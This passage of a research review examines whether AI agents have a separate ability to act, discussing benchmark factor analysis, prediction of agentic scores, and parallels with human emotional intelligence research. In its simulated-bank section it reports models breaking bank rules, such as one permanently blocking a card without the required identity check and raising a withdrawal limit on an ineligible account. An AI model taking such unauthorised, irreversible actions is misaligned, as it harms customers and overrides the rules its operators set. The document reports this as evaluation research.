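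*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis based on data from the same leaderboard, proposes a way to separate a model's size from its abilities. Factor analysis allows for error in the scores but leaves out size, so its main factor is often a proxy for size. Methods based on scaling laws predict performance from size but don't allow for error in the scores, so they also fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences abilities without fully determining them, and abilities influence scores, which also contain error.

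The thesis reports that its ability estimates predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. The model also fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. No agentic tasks were involved, so the result bears only on the method. The analysis would also be hard to repeat for the best agents, because companies often keep the size of their models secret. Krakauer could find the size of only 13 of his 39 models.

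Correlations between benchmarks can change with the choice of models, and model size doesn't fully explain why. In the leaderboard's full set of 4,576 models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. An analyst with only the smaller table would have reported a trade-off between two abilities. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes, but the correlations were still 0.32 and −0.63 after they corrected for size, so something else about the selection must matter. Tables of agentic scores usually cover a few dozen prominent models, so they are open to the same error.

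### Maker

Models from one company share training data, methods and often a harness. Suppose companies A and B each release three models, which score 50, 60 and 70 on knowledge. A's models score 30, 40 and 50 on action, and B's score 45, 55 and 65. Within each company, knowledge predicts action perfectly. Across all six models the correlation is only 0.74, entirely because B's models score 15 points higher on action than A's at the same level of knowledge. B may have trained its models on browser recordings, which would be a real difference in the ability to act, or its harness may suit the benchmark better. The six models come from only two companies, so they provide very little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

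Subtracting each company's average from its models' scores removes the differences between companies, including any real advantage a company has gained by training for action. Looking for the same pattern within several companies is more informative. If models that repair programs better than their knowledge predicts also rebook flights better than it predicts, and this holds separately among Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, the factor can't just reflect which company made a model. Epoch's second component, which has Claude models at one extreme and OpenAI models at the other, has not passed that test.

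Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in public leaderboard scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, how it was adapted for use, and its contributor, meaning the source of the submission and its documentation. The contributor accounted for about 9 percent, more than architecture or adaptation did. They warn against reading this as the effect of particular people, since the contributor label also reflects unrecorded differences in training. Many entries are also merged, compressed or lightly retrained copies of a few original models. A thousand such entries may contain only a handful of independent observations, which can make a factor look far more certain than it is.

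A model's source also influences agents' results. On SWE-bench Verified, Sha and Zhao's third component accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, but it separates agents built on freely downloadable models from those built on a company's private ones.

### Working style

Two agents can work in consistently different ways without one being better than the other. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of agentic task. In a sample of 27,803 records, they had a language model label the behaviour in each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From the labels they computed features such as how often an agent plans straight after evaluating a result. They also measured the agents' choice of words.

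An agent may plan a lot because the task requires it or the harness prompts it to. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated each feature as an average plus separate effects for the task, the harness and the model, and subtracted the task and harness effects. The equation has to include the model because otherwise, if a harness was used mostly with one model, that model's habits would be counted as effects of the harness and subtracted too. The researchers then kept only the features that were stable from run to run, held up across tasks and differed between models, which left 79 of 318.

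Factor analysis reduced these to two factors for actions and four for language. Two of the six are planfulness, which is high when an agent states its next move at almost every step, and deliberateness, which is high when it analyses what it has observed before acting. The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one kind of task each time, and both factors always reappeared in nearly the same form. Deliberateness is therefore a stable factor found entirely in agents' behaviour, but it correlates at only 0.06 with success, which shows that a factor can be real and general without measuring how well an agent acts.

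Planfulness is harder to dismiss because it correlates at 0.38 with success, but it correlates at 0.42 with release date. If success correlated at 0.5 with release date, controlling for date would reduce the correlation between planfulness and success to about 0.22. The success rates are also plain averages over each model's runs, not adjusted for the different tasks the models attempted.

Planfulness is also partly a marker of which company made the model. Of the 18 OpenAI models in the study, 15 score below average, and the exceptions are GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models may score low because they plan in private reasoning that the records don't contain. That probably isn't the full explanation, because OpenAI's two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also score low.

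The labels are not very reliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement with the language model was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11.

A questionnaire can't replace watching how the agents act. The models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the six factors. Zhao and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap", but it concerns how models describe themselves, so it is different from the knowing-doing gap.

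### Level of detail

A researcher can enter a 100-question benchmark into the analysis as 100 columns or as a few category averages. Suppose 98 questions test one ability and the other two test a different one. Those two questions supply 2 percent of the variation if every question has its own column, but half if the researcher averages the questions for each ability into one column.

Sha and Zhao found an effect of this kind in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models use software tools correctly. Its 20 categories include using several tools together, web search and longer dialogues. Across 109 models, the second component accounted for 26 percent of the variation in category scores. In the answers to individual questions, it accounted for only 5 percent, while the first component accounted for 81 percent. On this basis, they warn that aggregate scores can inflate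 the apparent number of dimensions by up to five times. The warning applies to AQ because using tools is part of acting. Someone working from category scores might report a second tool-using ability that has little support in the individual questions.

Finer scores can also produce more dimensions instead of fewer, so fivefold inflation is not a general rule. MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 when Sha and Zhao use its 14 subject scores, but 6.8 when they use individual questions. Part of this difference is spurious, because each answer is either right or wrong, and such data produce many small components even when there are few abilities. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29, but only about eight of its components are larger than those in shuffled data. When the researchers split the models into random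 halves, only the first component reappeared reliably, and the second was marginal.

The study covers 22 benchmarks, including agentic ones such as SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, but it analyses most of them separately. It can therefore show how many dimensions a single agentic benchmark measures, but not whether several measure the same one. To test that, a researcher needs a table in which each agentic task has its own column alongside columns for knowledge questions. The factor should still appear when the researcher replaces the tasks with averages.

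### Noise

Random error lowers the correlation between tests. A test's reliability is the correlation between two runs of it on the same models. Even if two tests measure exactly the same ability, their expected correlation is only the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

Suppose models have just one ability. Knowledge tests have a reliability of 0.95, while agentic tests have a reliability of 0.70, because a single slip can ruin a long run. Two knowledge tests will then correlate at 0.95, a knowledge test and an agentic test at √(0.95 × 0.70), or 0.82, and two agentic tests at 0.70. The drop from 0.95 to 0.82 comes entirely from the lower reliability of agentic tests, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a separate ability to act. The correlations between agentic tests help rule this out, because here agentic tests correlate less with each other than with knowledge tests.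 Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in Thorndike's tests of social intelligence.

Errors that several tests share can create a false factor. If a faulty harness cuts off the same models on three agentic benchmarks, their scores on all three will fall together and form a separate factor.

An analyst can also mistake noise for structure by allowing too many factors or too many links between them. Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's benchmarks, using repeated random samples of questions. They measured how badly each structure fitted the data (lower is better) and how well it predicted answers not used in the fitting (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

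| Structure | Misfit | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

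The most flexible structure, in the last row, fits best but predicts poorly because it has fitted noise in the data. A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors both fits and predicts well. Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. If a structure fits almost as well with the questions shuffled, its good fit comes from its flexibility rather than the benchmarks' content.

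In every structure, some questions still had more in common than the factors could explain, which can happen when questions are near-duplicates. But the general factor rose with model size at a much steadier rate across groups of submissions than the raw scores did. The reliability of that rate was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for the raw scores.

The same comparison could be used to test for an action factor. A researcher could start with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, then add one factor shared by all the agentic benchmarks. If the new factor improves the fit but not the prediction of held-out answers, it is probably noise.

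## Predict action from other abilities

A predictive test can show whether a separate dimension is needed without extracting any factors. If scores from outside any agent environment predict agentic scores well for models not used to fit the prediction rule, and adding a record of how the models acted doesn't improve the predictions, a separate dimension is unnecessary. Psychologists call the improvement from an added measure its incremental validity, a criterion that Zhu (2026) credits to Sechrest (1963) in *One Capability or Many?*.

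### How to score a prediction

A rule with enough adjustable weights can reproduce every score it was fitted to and still fail on a new model. Held-out prediction guards against this. The researcher sets one model aside, fits the rule to the others, predicts the missing score, and repeats this for each model.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses. Suppose a rule predicts 46 and 62 for two held-out models that really score 40 and 70. It misses by 6 and 8 points, so its mean absolute error is 7. Whether 7 is good depends on how much models differ. If they all scored between 48 and 52, a guess of 50 would do better without using any information. The skill measure Q² therefore compares the rule with a guess, namely the average score of the training models:

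Q² = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − training average)².

If the training average is 50, the guess is off by 10 points for one model and 20 for the other. The squared errors add up to 100 for the rule and 500 for the guess, so Q² is 0.8. Q² is 1 for a perfect rule, 0 for a rule that does as well as the guess, and negative for one that does worse.

### A hundred short questions in place of an agent

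Agentic benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars to run. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheap substitute. They used the scores of 14 models from eight developers on four agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (software repairs with screenshots), SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug) and GAIA (questions answered by browsing and using tools). Every model ran in the same harness. To predict these scores, they could draw on the same models' results on 44,238 short items from 19 non-agentic benchmarks.

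For each agentic benchmark, they cut this pool to 100 items, using only the 13 training models. They chose some items by rank correlation, which measures how closely an item's results rank the models in the same order as the agentic benchmark. They chose the rest by multiplying that correlation by the item's leverage, a measure of how much it contributes to the main components of the whole pool. This favours items that reflect broad differences between models. They fitted a weighted sum to each group of items and blended the two predictions. An agentic benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so they also fitted the weights to many resampled versions of its scores, in which some tasks count twice and others not at all. Without the resampling, the average error rises from 3.80 to 4.57 points.

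| Agentic benchmark | Mean absolute error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Song and colleagues also tried the lasso, a standard method that picks and weights items in a single step. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.51 points for the models used to fit it and 5.69 points for held-out models, which shows why testing on held-out models matters.

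The lasso runs also give a rough baseline for the 3.80-point error. With the heaviest penalty tested, the lasso's predictions had a rank correlation of zero with the real scores, yet their average error was only 7.49 points because the models scored fairly close together. Using the 100 items therefore cuts the error of an uninformed guess roughly in half, which is a substantial gain but less impressive than "under 4 percent" sounds.

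SWE-bench Verified has the smallest prediction error but also the lowest rank correlation. When models score within a few points of each other, even a small error can put them in the wrong order. The real order on SWE-bench Verified is also doubtful, because Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in its top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

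### Which items predicted action

Every item in the pool counts as a test of reasoning and of following instructions. The table shows how many items in each set of 100 also tested something more specific. An item can count in more than one column.

| Benchmark predicted | Planning | Tool calls | Correcting errors | Understanding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 39 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11 | 12 | 3 | 65 |
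| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| SWT-bench | 56 | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The pool includes tool calling, planning and debugging, so the result does not show that knowledge alone predicts action. Planning on request still counts as knowledge, but the tool-calling items are closer to acting. They come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which includes some categories that involve web search and longer dialogues. However, the set for SWT-bench contains no tool calls or debugging, and its predictions were among the best at ranking the models. Removing the action-like items from the pool and repeating the selection would show how much they contribute, but Song and colleagues did not do this.

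The choice of items is also a poor guide to what agents need. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only repairs, yet 65 of the 100 items chosen to predict it involve images. Song and colleagues explain that visual puzzles separate the strongest models, while most models already manage the easy coding items. Some items may also have been selected by luck. Suppose an item has nothing to do with acting and six of the 13 training models get it right. The chance that those six are the top six or the bottom six on the agentic benchmark is 2 in 1,716. In a pool of 44,238 such items, about 50 would sort the models perfectly by accident. The held-out results show that the selection as a whole isn't an accident, but they don't rule out luck for any single item.

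Holding out one model at a time also makes the task easier. Eleven of the 14 models share a developer with another model in the study, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex do, so the rule has usually been fitted to a model similar to the one it predicts. The predictions may therefore reflect a model's developer as well as its abilities.

### Other predictions of the same kind

The success of PACE fits earlier results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used simple benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, after fitting the prediction rule on much weaker models. The rule gave a large weight to short programming problems. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) projected scores on SWE-bench Verified for early 2026, partly through a general capability component. It projected 55 percent for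 agents in a simple harness and 85 percent for agents with more specialised support, a 30-point difference that general capability did not determine.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model predict hidden scores best. They also looked for a small set of tests that could predict all the others. Five tests, none of them agentic (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), predicted the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That error covers all kinds of benchmarks, so it could be larger for agentic ones alone.

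A single outside test predicts action less well. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests but differed markedly in the abilities an agent needs to do mathematics. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual understanding that agents need, had rank correlations of only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general benchmarks. But its questions about spatial planning ranked 12 models in much the same order as an interactive benchmark of physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895. Questions about the relevant kind of situation may therefore predict action well even where general questions don't. If so, the general questions failed because they left out a subject, and their failure is not evidence that acting is a separate ability.

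### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

Unlike these studies, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, examined whether watching a model act adds information beyond its outside scores. They studied 15 commercial and open models from eight developers as the models served simulated bank customers. The models had to look up rules, check identities and change accounts, and the environment gave a reward if the bank's records were correct at the end. The data are 1,451 complete conversations, 96 or 97 per model.

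Each model has seven "foundational" scores from outside the bank.

| Score | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Task understanding | Keeping track of instructions in long conversations |
| Information selection | Finding the right passages in a very long text |
| Knowledge use | MMLU-Pro |
| Context integration | Questions about long documents |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam |
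| Constrained expression | Obeying rules about the form of an answer |
| Self-monitoring | Giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones |

Each model also has seven operation scores for its conduct in the bank: interpreting the goal, tracking the state of the task, planning, selecting actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors, and deciding when to stop or transfer the customer. An automated annotator listed what each task required, then scored each operation in the conversation as 0 (failed), 0.5 (partly satisfied) or 1 (satisfied). It scored recovery only if the agent had made an error it could still fix.

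With so few models, Guo and colleagues needed a method that resists overfitting. Using both sets of scores gives 14 inputs for at most 14 training models, enough for ordinary least squares to fit every model perfectly. They used ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty, with α set to 10, discourages large weights. They also held out all of one developer's models at a time, so the rule used to predict Claude models was fitted without any Claude models.

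| Used to predict a model's reward | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training models | none | 8.46 | 0 |
| Foundational scores | 0.416 | 6.91 | 0.382 |
| Operation scores | 0.693 | 4.83 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.776 | 4.63 | 0.733 |

At first glance, action seems to need a separate dimension. Foundational scores predict part of the reward, and adding operation scores, which measure observed action, improves the prediction a great deal. Once the operation scores are included, the foundational scores improve the prediction only slightly.

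### Gemini falls short and Claude exceeds its prediction

Guo and colleagues also used the foundational scores to predict the operation scores. The residual, the observed score minus the predicted one, shows whether a model acts better or worse than its outside scores suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on most of the outside tests, and its predicted overall operation score is 68.54, the highest of the 15 models. Its observed score is 54.8, above only MiniMax M3's, which gives a residual of −13.74. Gemini fell short on all seven operations, by amounts ranging from 9.57 points in tracking the state of the task to 16.97 in monitoring progress. Another Google model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, came within 0.51 points of its prediction, so the shortfall isn't common to Google's models.

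The three Claude models scored 5.5 to 8.0 points higher than predicted overall, and each scored higher than predicted on every operation. The excess was especially large on recovery, at 9.84 points for Sonnet 5, 19.63 for Opus 5 and 21.38 for Fable 5. This pattern seems related to Epoch's "Claudiness", but without the weakness in mathematics and vision that made that component hard to interpret. Because the rule was fitted without any Claude models, the residual includes anything the family shares, whether an ability, a style of working or a good fit with the harness.

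The residuals depend on weak predictions. For the overall operation score, Q² is 0.373 but the rank correlation is 0.168, so the predicted ranking barely matches the actual one. Most of the apparent skill comes from MiniMax M3, which has by far the lowest scores in task understanding and information selection, as well as the lowest operation score. The rule's prediction for that model is off by 4.46 points, whereas the training average is off by about 15. Leaving MiniMax M3 out of the two sums in the formula lowers Q² to about 0.13, so the foundational scores do little to predict the operation scores of the other 14 models.

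The foundational scores lose most of their predictive value when the penalty α is chosen more strictly. Guo and colleagues settled on 10 after trying several values on the full set of models. When they instead chose α separately for each training set, using only that set, the average error for the overall operation score rose from 4.47 to 7.99, which is worse than the 5.92 from simply guessing the average. For the reward, the foundational scores had an error of 7.80, barely better than guessing. The operation scores were still useful for predicting the reward, with an error of 4.84, but adding the foundational scores raised it to 6.07.

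### Scores from the same conversations

The most serious objection to the gain from 0.382 to 0.733 is that the operation scores and the reward come from the same conversations. An agent that omits a required account change gets a lower operation score and also loses the reward, so the rule is partly predicting a result from a description of how it came about. The annotator didn't see the reward, but it worked from a statement of the required actions and valid end states, and its instructions mention "outcome anchors". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis measures prediction within one set of conversations.

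Luck makes the problem worse because each model attempted each task only about once. The tasks appear to be those of τ-Banking, on which published results for leading models were around 25 percent, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). With 97 tasks and a 25 percent success rate, chance alone can move a model's reward by up to about 4.4 points (100 × √(0.25 × 0.75/97)). The joint rule's typical error (root mean square) is 5.38 points. This is so close to the limit set by chance that the rule is probably predicting some of the chance variation, since a lucky conversation raises both the operation scores and the reward. Operation scores from a different set of conversations would not have this advantage.

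The annotations add uncertainty. The automated system accepted its own labels for 1,439 of the 1,451 conversations, and an AI assistant decided the other 12. Nobody reports how often two people would have agreed with these labels.

Banking is also a single domain, and it requires a lot of knowledge. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built τ-Banking around some 700 interlinked policy documents that the agent has to search during the conversation. An agent can fail because it never finds the rule about stolen cards, and none of the seven foundational scores measures that kind of search. *Learning on the Job* notes that the best models reach only about 40 percent even when they are given the necessary documents, so search isn't the only difficulty.

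### Do the gaps persist?

Guo and colleagues ran two checks that avoid some of these problems. In the first, they split 93 tasks that every model had attempted into sets of 37 and 56, keeping similar scenarios together, and calculated the residuals separately for each set. The overall residuals had a rank correlation of 0.80 between the sets (95 percent interval 0.30 to 0.84). In 20 further splits, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. Luck in one set of conversations can't carry over to another, so the residuals reflect something lasting about the models.

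The stable residuals are the study's best evidence for a further dimension. They show that the seven scores miss something but don't identify what it is, and it need not be an ability to act. The same foundational scores produced the predictions for both sets of tasks, and some of them come from public sources that used different settings. If one of these public scores overstates Gemini's ability, Gemini will fall short of its predicted results in both sets. A lasting weakness in searching documents would have the same effect.

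The residuals for individual operations are less stable, except in monitoring progress, where they had a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets of tasks. The correlation for recovery was 0.01. Recovery is also one of the two operations that the foundational scores predict worst, with a Q² of 0.175. That low figure is weak evidence that recovery is a part of acting that exams can't measure, because a score this inconsistent between sets of tasks is hard to predict from anything. Recovery depends on the agent first making an error that it can repair, so some models may have had few chances to show it. Monitoring progress, which includes noticing that a step has failed or is still pending, is now a stronger candidate for a distinct ability.

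In the other check, Guo and colleagues had three models continue old conversations from 18 saved points, with the same history, account data and tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule at least once from six of the 18 points, GLM-5.2 from three and Claude Fable 5 from one. In a stolen-card case, Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required identity check in all three repetitions. Adding an instruction to check the applicable requirements before acting made no difference. In another case, Gemini correctly raised the cash-withdrawal limit on one account, then also raised it on an account that didn't qualify.

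The shared starting points rule out the explanation that Gemini had merely got itself into worse situations earlier in the conversations. However, there were few starting points, and they included cases the researchers had already inspected. Differences of six, three and one out of 18 are suggestive at best. Also, nobody asked Gemini in a separate session whether a bank may block a card without an identity check, so it could have broken a rule because it didn't know the rule.

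Models with better operations tend to get better results, but a third experiment gives reason to interpret the operation scores cautiously, because improving one operation at one moment rarely changes the result. Guo and colleagues took 38 saved cases from three models, made a single step better or worse, and let the conversation continue. In 12 of 17 groups of cases, the average effect on the reward was zero. In one case, correcting the name of a tool led to success once but not again.

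### Why the two studies differ

The two studies are compatible because Song and colleagues never added observed action to their rule. They differ in how well outside scores predict. The 100 items cut the error of an uninformed guess by about half, while the seven foundational scores cut it by 18 percent, from 8.46 to 6.91.

Several differences in design make that result more likely. PACE selected a new set of items for each agentic benchmark, while the banking study used the same seven scores throughout. PACE could also use plans and tool calls as predictors, but the banking study counted planning and choosing actions as operations and left them out of its foundational scores. PACE's training data usually included a sibling of the held-out model. Three of PACE's four targets also involve software, which its item pool covers well, whereas none of the outside tests in the banking study concerned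 bank policies.

PACE supports the view that acting consists of abilities that short questions can measure, if the questions are well chosen. The banking study suggests instead that two models can have the same abilities and still differ in how well they use them on the job, which is the looser version of the compound view. Both views fit the evidence so far, because nobody has shown how accurate the banking predictions would be with better questions, or whether adding observations of models acting would reduce the errors that remain in PACE.

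### A comparison that would decide

Nobody seems to have repeated either study by November 2026, but later work has produced methods that would help. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) aims to estimate an agent's score on a whole benchmark from records of its runs on a few of the tasks and complete records from earlier agents. Most of the runs that count towards the score are therefore separate from those used to predict it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) starts from a model's responses to other tasks, which could include ordinary questions. As described, neither method compares predictions based on scores on other abilities with predictions based on observed action.

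A decisive comparison could use 30 models from at least ten developers, holding out one developer's models at a time. The researcher would predict each model's reward on terminal tasks from three sets of information. The first would contain only answers to questions, including questions about the terminal tasks. The second would add isolated parts of acting, such as writing one tool call or correcting a faulty program without running it. The third would add scores for operating a browser, so that the evidence of action came from different tasks in a different environment. The researcher would choose every regularization penalty using only the training models.

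An improvement at the last step would still need a control, because any extra test improves the prediction when scores are noisy. Suppose that models have only one ability and that any two tests of it correlate at 0.8. One knowledge test then accounts for 64 percent of the variation in an agentic score. Adding either another agentic test or a second knowledge test raises the share to 71 percent. The operation scores therefore have to improve the prediction more than an equal number of additional question scores of the same reliability would.

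Zhu shows why the researcher should also predict some knowledge tests. He took 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, including Terminal-Bench and a banking test, and predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. With the best-fitting linear rules, three factors predicted better than one, lowering the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. (With rules built from decision trees, one factor did better.) Under the linear rules, three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the advantage was not specific to work and does not suggest that practical work needs a dimension of its own. The 11 predictors also included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu says that withholding all four at once would be a sharper test, but he did not run it.

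| Result of the comparison | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Questions predict the reward, and nothing else helps | No separate dimension |
| Isolated pieces help, and observed action then adds nothing | The PACE reading: acting is the sum of testable parts |
| Action in a browser helps to predict reward in a terminal, but not knowledge scores | A distinct ability to act |
| Action in a browser helps to predict everything | A better measure of general ability |
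| Only earlier action in the terminal helps | Familiarity with one environment or harness |

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) puts the cost of an average run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. At that rate, running 30 models three times each on a benchmark of that size would cost between $31,500 and $45,000, which is not prohibitive. The repeated runs would also show how much of each score is luck. The banking study could not show this because it had only about one attempt per task.

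## Compare action with social skill

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether social skill is a separate ability in people. Believers in AQ face the same problems of definition and measurement. The two debates also overlap, because using social skill usually means acting.

### Social intelligence in people

Thorndike (1920), in *Intelligence and Its Uses*, divided human intelligence into three kinds. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, such as words, formulas and laws. Mechanical intelligence deals with things, from knives and lathes to rivers and storms. Social intelligence deals with people, and he described it as the ability "to act wisely in human relations". (This was Edward Thorndike, the father of the R. L. Thorndike whose 1936 data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension.)

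Thorndike had no separate intelligence for action, so his three kinds don't match Suleyman's IQ, AQ and EQ, though they look similar. In his account, mechanical and social intelligence both involve thinking and acting with things or people that are present. A historian or sociologist, who reasons about people in general, uses abstract intelligence. By that rule, even a model that answers written questions about emotions well shows only abstract intelligence.

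Thorndike thought people were fairly consistent within each kind of intelligence, so a successful politician would usually have made a good salesman, hotel clerk or confidence man. He expected large differences between kinds, as when a factory's best mechanic fails as a foreman. He thought he could test mechanical intelligence by giving people the pieces of a lock to put together. For social intelligence, he considered showing children photographs and asking which lady was worried, but he doubted that pictures could replace real people. The test he thought was needed would have tested action as well as social skill, because it required human beings to respond to, time to adapt the responses, and face, voice and gesture.

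Emotional intelligence, the idea behind the label EQ, came later. Salovey and Mayer's *Emotional intelligence* (1990) described it as a set of skills for recognising and expressing emotions accurately, regulating them in oneself and others, and using feelings to motivate, plan and achieve. Mayer and Salovey's *The intelligence of emotional intelligence* (1993) called it a type of social intelligence in which people use what they notice about emotions to guide their thinking and actions. Both definitions include some planning or action.

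In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) compared four kinds of statistical structure to test whether emotional intelligence belongs among the recognised mental abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory places narrow skills at the bottom, general intelligence at the top, and broad abilities such as visual processing in the second stratum between them.

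| Structure | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Unidimensional | One factor lies behind all the scores |
| Oblique | Several factors correlate, with nothing above them |
| Hierarchical | General intelligence influences group factors, which influence scores |
| Bifactor | General intelligence and group factors each influence scores directly |

Researchers concluded from ability tests that emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor, similar in standing to visual processing or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Ability tests score answers as better or worse by some outside standard.

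An ability can have this standing and still depend heavily on general intelligence. Suppose that any two broad abilities correlate at 0.60, entirely because general intelligence influences both equally. General intelligence then accounts for 60 percent of the variation in each, and the other 40 percent is specific to that ability. If an action factor had the same standing, the share of variation specific to action would be about as large as in the invented table of three knowledge tests and three action tests.

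*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) analysed 830 people's scores on different tests and also found that a hierarchical structure fitted emotional intelligence best. A later analysis, *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence*, found that only emotion regulation had enough reliable variation beyond general ability to justify interpreting its score separately. So a group factor may be real even though most of the subtests under it reliably measure little except general ability.

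These results don't extend to every test that claims to measure emotional intelligence. Daniel Goleman's 1995 book popularized the term, but according to Noba's *Emotional Intelligence*, his model mixes emotional skills with ordinary cognitive intelligence and personality traits. Critics object that self-report questionnaires mostly measure personality traits. Someone who ticks "I stay calm under pressure" may have a calm temperament or may simply think well of himself. Evans addresses this problem in a doctoral thesis by separating ability from emotional personality traits and treating emotion regulation as the means by which both affect a person's emotional life.

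Questionnaires are even less useful for models. Zhao and colleagues found almost no relation between models' answers to a personality questionnaire and their behavior as agents.

### What carries over to models

A factor describes how the members of a population differ. People differ because of their genes and upbringing, while models differ because of their training data, size and budget, so the factors found in people may not appear in models. For example, a developer could train a model on millions of counselling sessions and create a gap between social skill and mathematics that no group of people has shown.

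Some evidence suggests that abilities don't always divide in models the way they do in people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes a study in which Yu and colleagues gave models standard psychological tests of empathy. In people, these tests separate cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). GPT-4's answers showed the same division at a lower overall level, but a Llama 3 model's did not. The tests were written for people and adapted only superficially, so the difference may be partly due to how the models handled the questions.

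The methods of the human research transfer better than its results. MacCann and colleagues compared their preferred structure with alternatives, and others repeated the analysis with new tests. Researchers could do the same for AQ. The human research also shows that a popular label can refer to a real ability even when many tests sold under that label measure something else.

### Written tests of emotional skill

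*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), the first well-known test of emotional intelligence in language models, seemed to show that it was not a separate ability. Models read a dialogue and predicted how intensely each character felt certain emotions. Scores on the 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, so either test accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the other. Paech suggested that both tests might capture similar aspects of broad intelligence.

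A correlation that high depends as much on the models of 2023, which ranged from very weak to very strong, as on the test. If a later group of models varied only a quarter as much on MMLU, while the part of the emotional scores that MMLU doesn't explain varied as much as before, the correlation would be about 0.71. The large differences between weak and strong models could therefore have hidden a modest difference between emotional skill and knowledge.

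The old correlation can't be applied to the third version of EQ-Bench, which works very differently. Models now take part in difficult role-plays, and another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares their responses in pairs. The wins and losses are converted into an Elo score, as in chess. The leaderboard also rates traits such as warmth, compliance and moralising. These traits are closer to Suleyman's idea of EQ as tone and style, but a compliant model isn't necessarily socially skilful.

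The role-plays are also less interactive than they sound. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes 45 scenarios, most of them pre-written prompts over three turns. If the user's next message is already written, it will be the same whether the model soothes or insults her. Such a test can measure whether a response seems kind or perceptive, but not whether it has the intended effect on the user.

The most careful comparison with people is *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), which uses five ability tests that psychologists had already published. Six models took the tests: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores come from the tests' original samples.

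| Test | What it asks | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Which emotion a situation causes | 60% | 78% |
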